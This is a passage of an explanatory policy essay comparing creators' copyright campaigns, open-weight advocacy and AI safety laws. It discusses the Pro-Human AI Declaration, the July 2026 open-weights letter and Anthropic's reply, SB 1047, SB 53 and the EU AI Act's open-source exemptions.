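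The campaign accuses some of the world's richest technology companies of "illegal mass harvesting" of copyrighted works. It wants them to pay for licences, and wants creators to be able to refuse. It cites the licensing deals that several AI companies have signed as evidence that this is practical. Those deals are mostly with large rights holders, so they don't show that a company could find and pay millions of illustrators. In IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the 'Stealing Isn't Innovation' Campaign* (2026), a supporter replied that workable ways to license independent creators' work at scale already exist, but can't get started while developers insist on using the work for free.

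The campaign's demands apply equally to open and closed models. They are also better suited to companies than to individuals. For example, a licensing deal with a large developer would not cover the person who trained an adapter at home on Greg Rutkowski's paintings.

SAG-AFTRA has been more flexible on training than the statements it has signed. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA 'Strongly Supports' Trump's AI Policy Framework, Says Members 'Deserve Protection'* reports that in March 2026 the union agreed with the Trump administration that courts should settle disputes over unauthorised training. A court could find such training lawful, although the sentence the union signed in 2024 says nobody should permit it. In the same announcement, the union insisted that its members' voices and likenesses are not raw material for companies to use without consent.

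### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

That same month SAG-AFTRA signed a much broader document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against large-scale risks from advanced AI, published the declaration's 33 principles. Its supporters had drafted the text at a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, according to Hardin (2026) in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*. The supporters included the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice.

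People from all three camps in the debate over open weights signed the declaration. Yoshua Bengio and Stephen Casper, the lead author of the paper on open-weight risks, endorsed it, as did the campaign groups PauseAI and ControlAI. Newton-Rex signed, along with the Professional Audiobook Narrators Association and several members of SAG-AFTRA's Los Angeles board. The openness side had fewer signatories, but they included Audrey Tang, who had signed Mozilla's statement as Taiwan's digital minister, and Lawrence Lessig, a founder of Creative Commons.

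The groups could all sign the declaration partly because its principles do not mention the subjects that divide them, including open weights, open source, copyright and the licensing of creative work. The preamble does warn of a race to replace humans as "creators, counselors, caregivers and companions". Endorsers also agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, so signing does not commit them to a particular law.

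The principle closest to the creators' complaint is that people should be able to see, correct and delete their personal data, including data in training sets. A narrator could argue that recordings of her voice are personal data because they identify her, but a novelist would find it much harder to argue this about a novel. The principle is therefore more useful to SAG-AFTRA's members, who sell their voices and appearance, than to illustrators or writers. It would also be hard to enforce against an open-weight model, because people who had downloaded the version trained on the narrator's recordings could keep using it.

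Other principles could restrict open release without naming it. One makes developers legally liable for "inadequate safety controls". If a developer publishes an image generator with a filter that users can remove in a minute, a court might well find that filter inadequate. Small developers would probably stop publishing weights long before a court ruled. Another principle opposes AI monopolies, and openness advocates could cite it in favour of release.

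### Whether a released model could have an off-switch

The declaration requires powerful AI systems to have mechanisms that let "human operators" shut them down promptly. Whether a released model could meet this requirement depends on who counts as an operator.

Whether a released model meets the demand depends on who counts as the operator. If ten thousand people download a model and run it on their own computers, each of them can stop their own copy in seconds. The model then meets the demand about as easily as a closed one does, provided the operator is whoever runs it. But nobody can stop all ten thousand copies, and a person using one to commit fraud has no reason to stop it, so a released model fails if the operator is the developer or a government. Closed models can pass this stricter test, as the forced shutdown of Mythos and Fable showed.

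Other parts of the declaration fit the stricter reading better. It says that humans should be able to "proscribe" AI systems as well as override them, and that independent overseers should be able to prohibit highly autonomous systems that might be hard to control. Since a ban after release would come too late, the declaration calls for a review of such systems before anyone develops them. Such a rule would permit some open-weight models and block the riskiest.

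Under either reading, an off-switch rule meant for systems that act on their own would hardly affect Stable Diffusion, which produces a picture on request and then stops. The rule would not help an illustrator who wants the model withdrawn.

### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

The declaration's supporters could leave open weights aside in March, but by July the question was hard to avoid in Washington. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the Trump administration considered several responses, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI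 model makers* (2026) reported on 21 July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly threatened such sanctions. There were also reports that officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The administration was divided, since David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had publicly championed open weights.

Twenty-five companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, answered on 24 July with an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it in his first post on X, which got more than 11 million views, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). The three leading sellers of closed models, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, did not sign.

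By the next day, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed 32 signatories, including OpenAI, and Google joined over the weekend. The programmer Simon Willison put the number at 235 on 2 August in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists about 270 names, including Amazon, Intel and the research collective EleutherAI.

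The signatories argued that open weights let a hospital or a small business use advanced AI without training a model or depending on one supplier. They conceded "real and distinct risks" but said that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie any protections to demonstrated harms.

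They also asked it to help start-ups get computing power and to invest in shared training datasets. The dataset request is the closest they came to the creators' complaint, but they did not say whose work the datasets would contain or who would be paid.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* pointed out that a company's business explains much of its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips, so it profits from every additional model that people run. On 27 July it went further and launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members call open models "defensive assets, not liabilities". OpenAI and Google earn money from closed models and had less to gain. But the letter did not oblige anyone to publish weights, so they gave up little by signing it. Masnick (2026) wrote in *open weights*, on the technology blog Techdirt, that their absence had quickly become the story.

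### Anthropic's refusal and reply

Anthropic did not sign, and critics including Sacks accused it of using safety to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei thought the ban under discussion would stop American businesses from using Chinese models but not criminals or foreign armies, and would mainly benefit American AI companies such as his own. He proposed instead that the United States stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. He also wanted it to deter industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their chips would otherwise allow. Finally, he wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

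He accepted much of the letter, including its claims that open weights widen access and give customers more control. He also agreed with the signatories that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right way to deal with distillation. But he rejected their confidence that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. His main example was the risk of engineered viruses. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions, whereas the signatories wanted rules to come after harm had been demonstrated. This is their main disagreement, and it matters most for models that could do great harm the first time someone misused them.

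Masnick was not persuaded, and accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open-weight models good. This is exaggerated, because Amodei would exempt less capable models from testing. But Masnick has a point, because many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which would lose access to both chips and distillation under Amodei's plan. Even a policy that doesn't mention open weights could therefore leave people with weaker models to download.

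The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reached a more favourable verdict. It judged that testing by capability and exempting small developers was the right structure, but that AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. It also warned that a rich company can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team.

On 28 July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed another letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. OpenAI's chief scientist signed too, days after his company had joined the letter on open weights. The two positions are compatible, because someone can want today's models to be open and still want the means to slow the development of much more capable ones.

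### Distillation and training on creative work

The letter's passage on distillation, which surprised Willison, is the part most relevant to creators. To distil a closed model, a developer sends it many questions, saves the answers and trains another model to answer in the same way. The second model gains some of the first one's ability with much less computing power than training from scratch would need.

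Closed laboratories object when a rival learns from their models without permission. In *Stealing the mind of a machine*, Karim (2026) discusses Anthropic's complaint that competitors had learned from its model Claude through millions of queries. He asks whether this is theft or just learning if nobody holds copyright in a model's outputs.

AI companies say that a model learns from artists' pictures much as a person does, and that training is fair use. The July letter defended distillation in similar terms, as part of "a long tradition of learning from, building upon, and improving existing technologies". It acknowledged legitimate concerns about "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models", but none on behalf of the people whose novels or paintings the models had learned from. Amodei's reply doesn't mention those people either.

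Mishcon de Reya found it hard to understand the closed laboratories' complaint that others take their models' outputs without permission, because the industry had itself faced lawsuits over pirated books. The firm said that making this complaint after taking other people's work without permission "requires more explanation than it has received".

A closed laboratory could point to some differences between distillation and the collection of illustrators' pictures. Its customers agree to terms of service that commonly forbid using the outputs to build a competing model. Mishcon de Reya considers breach of contract the strongest legal argument against distillation in most cases, though a contract does not bind a company that got the outputs from somebody else. Most illustrators never had an agreement with the companies that collected their pictures. Amodei can add that his concern is national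 security, because distillation helps an authoritarian state catch up, which an illustrator can't claim about a copied painting.

In other respects the creators have the better case. Illustrators usually own the copyright in their pictures, while American law generally gives none to material a machine produced without a human author. A laboratory also charges for the queries its rival sends, and it can close the rival's account when it notices. Illustrators received nothing, and many found out years later that their pictures had been used.

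National security might justify a rule against distillation by foreign rivals even if training on art needed no permission. It doesn't justify the more general claim that taking a model's outputs is theft while training on an artist's pictures is learning. A laboratory that makes that claim needs to explain why its own work deserves more protection than the work it trained on.

The two complaints can also concern the same model. Suppose a company trains a closed model on a novel without a licence, and a rival then distils that model and publishes the resulting weights. The novel has indirectly influenced the open-weight model, although the rival may never have had a copy. A crackdown on distillation would protect the company from its rival but would not pay the novelist. If the company bought a licence, the novelist would be paid once, but the open-weight model would remain available and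 unlicensed unless the licence also covered distillation.

### Signatories and absentees

No union, guild or campaign for creators is among the roughly 270 names on the July letter, and none is known to have publicly backed Anthropic's reply. This is weak evidence of what they think, because the letter came from companies and unions may not have been asked to sign. They also had little reason to back either side. The letter's signatories wanted more shared training data but didn't mention payment, and Anthropic had recently reached a settlement with authors and publishers that covered half a million books.

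Some companies with a stake in creative work did sign, including Spotify, Comcast and Bria. Spotify distributes music, and Comcast owns Universal, the film studio that has sued Midjourney for copyright infringement. Midjourney's models are closed, so Comcast can object to their training and support open weights without contradicting itself. Bria, an image-generation company, trains on licensed pictures and has published weights, much like the hypothetical studio that pays its illustrators and then releases its model. Fairly Trained, the nonprofit that Newton-Rex runs, has certified Bria's training as licensed. Stability AI, whose release of Stable Diffusion started much of the argument, is not on the list.

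Several people and organisations have put their names to more than one of the five statements.

| Signatory | Statements |
|---|---|
| SAG-AFTRA | Statement on AI Training (2024), Stealing Isn't Innovation, Pro-Human AI Declaration |
| Ed Newton-Rex | Statement on AI Training (organiser), Pro-Human AI Declaration |
| Joseph Gordon-Levitt, actor | Stealing Isn't Innovation, Pro-Human AI Declaration |
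| Human Artistry Campaign | Statement on AI Training, Stealing Isn't Innovation (organiser) |
| Audrey Tang | Mozilla's statement (2023), Pro-Human AI Declaration |
| Mozilla, Hugging Face, Mistral, EleutherAI | Mozilla's statement (through their staff), July 2026 letter |

TheWrap's *Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett Among 800 Creatives Condemning Big Tech* reports Gordon-Levitt's support for the January campaign. He, Newton-Rex and SAG-AFTRA each backed at least one of the creators' statements and a declaration that many AI safety advocates also signed. Tang backed both that declaration and a defence of openness. No prominent signatory of the creators' two statements also signed either defence of open models, and none of the organisations that endorsed the declaration signed the July letter. The 2024 statement has nearly 50,000 names, so some less famous people probably support both causes.

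The table shows which groups have signed the same texts. Signing a text together is easier than agreeing on a law. For example, SAG-AFTRA and PauseAI both endorsed a demand for human control, but neither promised to support the other's position on training data or the release of weights.

### What voters were asked

The Future of Life Institute also commissioned a survey on the declaration's themes. *New Poll* (2026) gives the results from 1,004 likely US voters surveyed online in February 2026, with a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points. Respondents first chose between two descriptions of the future. In one, AI serves people without replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, and companies are held accountable for harm. In the other, progress is fast, governments avoid heavy rules, and markets decide what works. Eighty per cent chose the first and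 10 per cent the second.

The first description combines so many attractive things that it is hard to tell which ones people were choosing. An openness advocate who fears concentrated power could pick it as readily as a safety advocate who fears losing control. The narrower questions are more useful. In one, eighty-three per cent agreed that powerful AI systems "must have mechanisms allowing human operators to promptly shut them down". But the question did not define an operator, who could be the person running a copy or the company that made it, so like the declaration it leaves the status of a released model unclear.

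Newton-Rex has cited another survey, by the AI Policy Institute, which Publishers Weekly summarised. In it, 66 per cent of respondents opposed letting AI companies train on publicly available data without permission, and 74 per cent wanted the companies to pay rights holders. These answers support the creators' complaint about training equally for open and closed models.

Neither survey was of creators, and none of the reported questions was about whether companies should be free to publish a model's weights. The same voters who wanted an off-switch also preferred, by 69 per cent to 16, to prevent AI monopolies and share the benefits broadly. Safety advocates could cite the support for an off-switch as a reason to oppose open release, while openness advocates could cite the answer on monopolies in its favour. To learn which mattered more to voters, a pollster would have to tell them that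 anyone can use a published model and nobody can recall it, then ask whether companies should be allowed to publish one.

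## How AI safety laws treat open models

Legislators who regulate advanced AI have to decide what a developer still owes the public after others have downloaded its model. California's legislature addressed this question in 2024 by passing SB 1047, a safety bill that performers and AI safety advocates supported and most open-source developers who took a position opposed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, exempts some open models from some duties. It gave each of these three groups part of what it wanted.

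### The models SB 1047 covered

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent disasters. The bill's definition of "critical harms" included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A developer would have had to write and follow a safety plan, test its model, and hire an outside auditor every year. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

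The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A common estimate of the operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (the words and word fragments in the training data). Meta's largest open-weight model that summer, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, less than half the threshold. Stable Diffusion cost about $600,000 to train, far below the $100 million threshold.

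The bill also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion resembles the marginal-risk test, except that other covered models did not count as "elsewhere". A developer therefore could not have excused a dangerous release by pointing to an equally dangerous covered model that was already online.

### Fine-tuned versions and the shutdown duty

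An earlier version of the bill, from April 2024, alarmed open-source developers. It counted any copy of a covered model as a derivative, modified or not, and required the original developer to take reasonable steps to stop people from causing critical harm with a derivative. If an outsider spent months retraining a published model for hacking, the company that first released it could have been responsible for the result.

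A developer that had not certified its model as safe also had to be able to shut down "all copies and derivative models" on computers in the control or possession of "a person". The text did not specify which person. If "a person" meant anyone with a copy, no company could have published an uncertified model and obeyed the law.

Legislators rewrote the rules on shutdown and derivatives in June. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for lawmakers by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explained that a developer could build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware that runs a model, that the shutdown rule no longer covered derivatives outside the developer's control, and that downloaded models would not contain an "immutable kill switch". The final text required a developer to be able to stop only the models and derivatives it controlled, so a company that published its weights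 would have needed to be able to shut down the copy on its own servers but not copies on other people's.

The bill did not require a company to be able to stop copies of a model it had given away, so the requirement covered a smaller share of copies as the company gave away more. The bill partly made up for this by requiring the company to assess the risks before release, including the risk that people would modify the model.

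Responsibility for fine-tuned versions was harder to settle. Under the June amendments, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations became responsible for it as its new developer. Below that threshold, the original developer remained responsible, and the committee doubted that the developer could guarantee the model's safety. A fine-tuner could change a model a great deal while staying far below the threshold. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning could begin to change a model's behaviour with about 200,000 tokens, whereas OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion, according to leaked figures.

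In August the legislature added a requirement that the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million before responsibility passed to the fine-tuner. Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener cited this threshold as a response to the open-source community's concerns. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned plain-language guide, confirms that anyone who spent less had no obligations. The threshold protected hobbyists and small companies but not the original developer.

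Read literally, the bill's final wording counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, so a copy that a criminal altered for $500 would not have counted. The original developer might still have been liable, because the bill also covered harm that the release of the original model had "materially enabled". No court had to decide whether the developer would be liable, because the bill was vetoed.

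### Performers' support for the bill

The political arm of the Center for AI Safety sponsored SB 1047 along with Economic Security California Action and the youth group Encode Justice. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". One of the four professors, Lawrence Lessig, founded Creative Commons, whose chief executive had signed Mozilla's defence of open AI in 2023.

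SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, wrote to Newsom in September urging him to sign the bill. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported that the union described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons, then explained its interest by citing deepfake pornography of its members and theft of their likenesses. The bill addressed neither problem, but the union called it "a measured first step". The union was also backing bills on digital replicas, including the federal NO FAKES Act.

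More than 125 actors, directors, musicians and producers then also sent a letter. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) lists Ava DuVernay, Pedro Pascal and Joseph Gordon-Levitt among them. They thanked Newsom for signing two state bills on digital replicas and argued that SB 1047 was about "protecting everyone". According to *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*, another Verge article, it was the first AI bill SAG-AFTRA had campaigned for that did not directly concern its industry. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much talk of a robot uprising as marketing, but he supported the bill because he thought the AI industry's billionaires were creating real risks.

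The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) came closest to combining the creators' complaint about training with the argument for safety. In a letter with a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, NAVA (2024) asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill that required developers to publish information about their training data.

NAVA's letter doesn't mention open weights or open source, and neither do the passages that The Verge and the Los Angeles Times quoted from the other two letters. The performers therefore supported the bill without taking a public position on the main objection of the open-source developers who were fighting it. Their support suggests that they distrusted large AI companies and worried about disasters as members of the public, not that they wanted to restrict open models. Most of the tools that copy a voice or face cost far less than $100 million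 to train, so the bill would not have covered them.

### Open-source developers and academics against it

In an August letter to Wiener, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster but objected that the bill required developers to promise too much about other people's behaviour. They wrote that the maker of a word processor can't guarantee that nobody will use it to draft a ransom note. The analogy is weaker for a model that can itself find and exploit security flaws. Also, an earlier version of the bill required "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, but the final text required "reasonable care".

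The three organisations also worried that start-ups and universities would pass the threshold as computing got cheaper, and they asked for a clear legal duty to keep it up to date. Since June the bill had already provided for annual updates from 2027, but only legislators could change the $100 million figure, except for inflation adjustments. Mozilla still objected in its *Statement on SB 1047* (2024), issued after the bill passed, that nothing required regulators to relax the thresholds as AI proved safe. It predicted that the bill would leave a few large companies in control of AI.

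The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li became the bill's best-known academic opponent. In Fortune, Li (2024) argued that a kill switch would "devastate the open-source community", because people would hesitate to build on software that somebody could delete. Her article appeared in August, two months after the committee had exempted downloaded copies from the shutdown requirement. The psychologist Gary Marcus pointed this out in a reply, *Dear Fei-Fei*. Mark Lemley, a law professor, knew that the bill had been amended for open-source developers but still expected compliance to be a significant burden. In Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*, he said these developers could not track every change to their code or ensure that an off-switch worked.

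Li's point about universities was stronger. Few academics could spend $100 million on training, but many depended on models that large companies gave away. If the risk of liability had persuaded Meta to keep its next model private, students would have lost a model to study. Bengio and his co-authors replied that the bill affected only very expensive models, which addressed the worry about direct costs but not the worry that companies would release fewer open models.

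Li, who opposed the bill, also complained that it ignored deepfakes and bias, which were the performers' main concern. Google and OpenAI opposed the bill too, although they sell closed models, so concern for open models does not explain all the opposition. Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

### The veto and SB 53

Newsom vetoed the bill, which aimed to prevent AI disasters, on 29 September 2024. He had just signed AB 2013, a law on AI training data that the voice actors' group NAVA had backed in the same letter.

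Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of their use. He argued that a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that a law ignoring it could give the public false confidence. The message does not mention open source, though earlier that month he had told an audience that he feared a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". His objection could justify much wider regulation of open models than SB 1047 would have imposed, because many of the models people run at home are small and specialised.

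A year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It dropped the duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism, the mandatory audit and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it. The Assembly committee's *SB 53* (2025) records the committee's July proposal to make developers disclose whether they could still shut a model down, but the law's publication rules don't include that requirement.

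SB 53 covers open releases without naming them. It defines deployment as making a model available for "use, modification, copying", so a company that publishes a model's weights has to report on it as it would on any other model. But the section on protecting weights from theft applies only to "unreleased" weights. A large developer can therefore publish a model it considers risky, provided it follows its own plan and discloses its assessments.

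| | SB 1047, April 2024 | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Who answers for a fine-tuned version | The original developer | The fine-tuner, if the work took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million | No specific rule |
| Shutdown of copies | All copies held by "a person" | Only those the developer controls | Not required |
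| Ban on risky releases | Yes, unless the developer had certified the model as safe | Yes | No |

Safety advocates therefore lost the provision that mattered most for open weights, a rule that could stop a model's release. Because nobody can recall a published model, such a rule does much more to control an open model than a shutdown mechanism on the developer's own servers.

### The European exemption, article by article

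The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and for the products companies build with them. Article 2 exempts open-source AI products from the Act unless they fall under its rules on prohibited uses, high-risk uses or the labelling of AI-made content. An open-source program that makes deepfakes, for example, must still meet the labelling rules.

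Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties that developers of general-purpose models have to regulators, customers and copyright holders. It exempts developers of open-source models from some of these duties, and Article 54 exempts those based outside the EU from appointing a representative there.

| Duty | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
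| Technical documentation for regulators, Article 53(1)(a) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model, 53(1)(b) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law, 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training data, 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, Article 54 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Risk tests, risk reduction, incident reports and security, Article 55 | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

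To meet the EU's test for open models, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, explained in guidelines from July 2025 that a model fails if its licence bans commercial use or requires very large companies to ask for separate permission. Meta's Llama licences include the second restriction. The EU's test is stricter about licences than the term "open weights", but looser about data than the Open Source Initiative's standard, because a developer can pass without revealing its full training data.

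Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By the estimate above, Llama 3.1 exceeds the European threshold, although SB 1047 would not have covered it. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which R1 was built, falls below that threshold. It uses 37 billion weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Newsom's complaint about size thresholds applies to the European law too, but the Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.

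Openness advocates gained relief from paperwork, which matters most to small teams without lawyers, and protection for people who adapt models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A hobbyist who trains an adapter on Greg Rutkowski's paintings therefore doesn't have to provide a copyright policy or a summary of the pictures.

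Safety advocates won a rule that the riskiest models don't get the exemption. The Act doesn't ban publishing such a model, but the developer has to assess and reduce its risks, which is difficult when others can remove the safeguards. The duty to protect weights from theft serves little purpose once the weights are public.

Creators kept the requirements for a copyright policy and a training-data summary, because the Act's drafters recognised that publishing weights does not necessarily reveal what a company trained on. But the policy only has to respect opt-outs. European copyright law lets companies copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has objected in a suitable form, and Ed Newton-Rex had already found that most creators miss opt-out schemes.

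The summary is also not very detailed. Under the Commission's template, developers list their main datasets and the largest tenth of the websites they copied from, and small companies give a shorter list. An illustrator might learn that a developer had copied a portfolio site she uses, but not whether the developer had copied her pictures.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It is not known to have fined a developer under these rules or ordered anyone to withdraw an open-weight model.

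Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. OpenAI could respond by switching off a closed model for European users. The developer of an open-weight model could only delete the official files and ask hosting sites to remove their copies. The Commission therefore has the most influence over an open model before its release, as Californian regulators would have had under SB 1047.

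Developers that put a model on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An artist who wants an official summary of the data used to train an early image generator may have to wait until then. Many of those models have small developers or are no longer maintained.

### What counts as open source

Developers have a financial interest in how "open source" is defined, because those whose models qualify for the exemption have fewer duties. The dispute over the term began earlier. In their 2024 letter on SB 1047, Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face said the bill's definition was too narrow. It required that people be free to modify and redistribute a model, but many developers published weights with restrictions meant to prevent misuse. The three organizations suggested that legislators work with the Open Source Initiative. The final bill did not define the term.

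The Initiative published its own definition that October. It requires developers to describe their training data but not to release it. The description must cover where the data came from, how the developer chose and processed it, and where others can get any part that is public or for sale. The Initiative argued that requiring release would exclude models trained on medical records or on material that a developer may lawfully use but not redistribute. Critics such as Bruce Schneier wanted the definition to require release. Meta objected that the definition was too strict, and continued to call Llama open source.

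Creators have reason to prefer the Initiative's position to Schneier's. If a developer published every novel it had trained on, anyone could download them, and the novelists would be worse off. A precise list of works would be enough for creators to find out whether theirs had been used. LAION-5B was close to this, since it listed pictures without containing them. The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst helped build a website where people could search LAION's data for their own work.

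Few developers now offer even that much. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August and found that none supplied the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Beside this finding, Mozilla's page mistakenly prints a ten-point list from the Initiative's older definition for ordinary software, which does not mention training data. The finding still makes sense against the Initiative's 2024 definition for AI, but it covers only releases Mozilla considered notable, and smaller projects do better.

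Apertus is a language model that two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Before training, they removed material from websites that had opted out of AI crawlers, even if others had collected it before the owners objected. The larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. This took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Apertus shows that a developer can document a fairly large model and still publish it. But the data could include work by an author who never heard about the opt-out, so the project doesn't meet the demand for consent in the creators' statements.

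Openness advocates also disagree about licences. A Californian law on labelling AI-made media requires a provider that licenses an image generator to revoke the licence of anyone who disables its hidden labels. In 2026 GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the image-model company Black Forest Labs asked legislators to use a bill, SB 1000, to change this requirement, arguing that open-source licences are meant to be permanent. Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), a nonprofit that defends free software, published a template letter for people who wanted to dispute that claim. Revoking a licence may be the closest the law can come to recalling a published model, because it could make it unlawful to keep using a copy, even though it wouldn't delete one.

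### Forcing developers to disclose their training data

Creators and strict open-source advocates both want to know what data a model was trained on. Open-source advocates want programmers to be able to rebuild the model, which requires knowing the data sources, how the developer filtered them and in what proportions it mixed them. Creators want to know whether their own work was included, as a novelist would with her novel. A detailed public record of the training data could serve both groups, whether or not the model's weights were open.

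Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a general summary of the data used to train generative AI systems available to Californians, including systems released as early as 2022. Such a summary may not help an individual artist, so in March 2025 SAG-AFTRA, the Concept Art Association and NAVA sponsored a further bill, AB 412, on the use of copyrighted works in training. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, opposed it, arguing that start-ups could not afford to trace the ownership of everything they used and that the bill would benefit the largest companies.

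The proposed federal TRAIN Act would avoid that problem by making developers answer individual requests. Senator Peter Welch introduced it in November 2024 and again in July 2025. A copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had trained on her work could ask a court clerk for a subpoena. The developer would have to hand over copies of the training material or records good enough to identify her work. If it refused, a court would presume it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

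The bill treats open and closed models alike. An illustrator could use it against Midjourney as easily as against Stability AI, and a developer that had already published its dataset could answer her with little effort. The bill would help SAG-AFTRA's members less than authors, because actors usually don't own the copyright in their films and the bill gives them no such right over their faces or voices. It also wouldn't require developers to get permission or pay. An illustrator who learned that a company had used her work would still have to negotiate or sue.

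Safety advocates have less need than creators' groups for public disclosure of training data. Regulators could use information about the data to check, for example, whether a model was trained on dangerous biology, but they could get it confidentially. The AI Act handles technical documentation this way, but it exempts the developers of most open models from providing it.

### Whether disclosure punishes the most open developers

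The strongest argument against disclosure is that it exposes honest developers to lawsuits. When Meta published its first Llama model in February 2023, its researchers listed the datasets they had used. One contained Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books. That July, a group of authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta and cited the list in their complaint. In its Llama 2 paper later that month, Meta described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta may have decided to be vague before the lawsuit, since the two events were close together, but other developers could see that its earlier disclosure had been used against it.

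EleutherAI, which included Books3 in a public dataset called the Pile, has had the same experience. Its head, Stella Biderman, argued in 2025 that copyright lawsuits had not changed where companies got their data but had made them much less willing to discuss it. If Biderman is right, developers benefit from hiding their sources under the current system.

This is a good argument against relying on voluntary disclosure, but a weaker one against a duty that applies to everyone, because closed companies would lose the advantage of staying silent. The TRAIN Act goes further by making silence a legal risk. Openness advocates can still object that a large company can survive the resulting lawsuits and a university can't. Legislators could give nonprofit researchers who disclose everything some protection from damages, but creators would then have to accept that the people who were most open about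 using their work might never pay for it.

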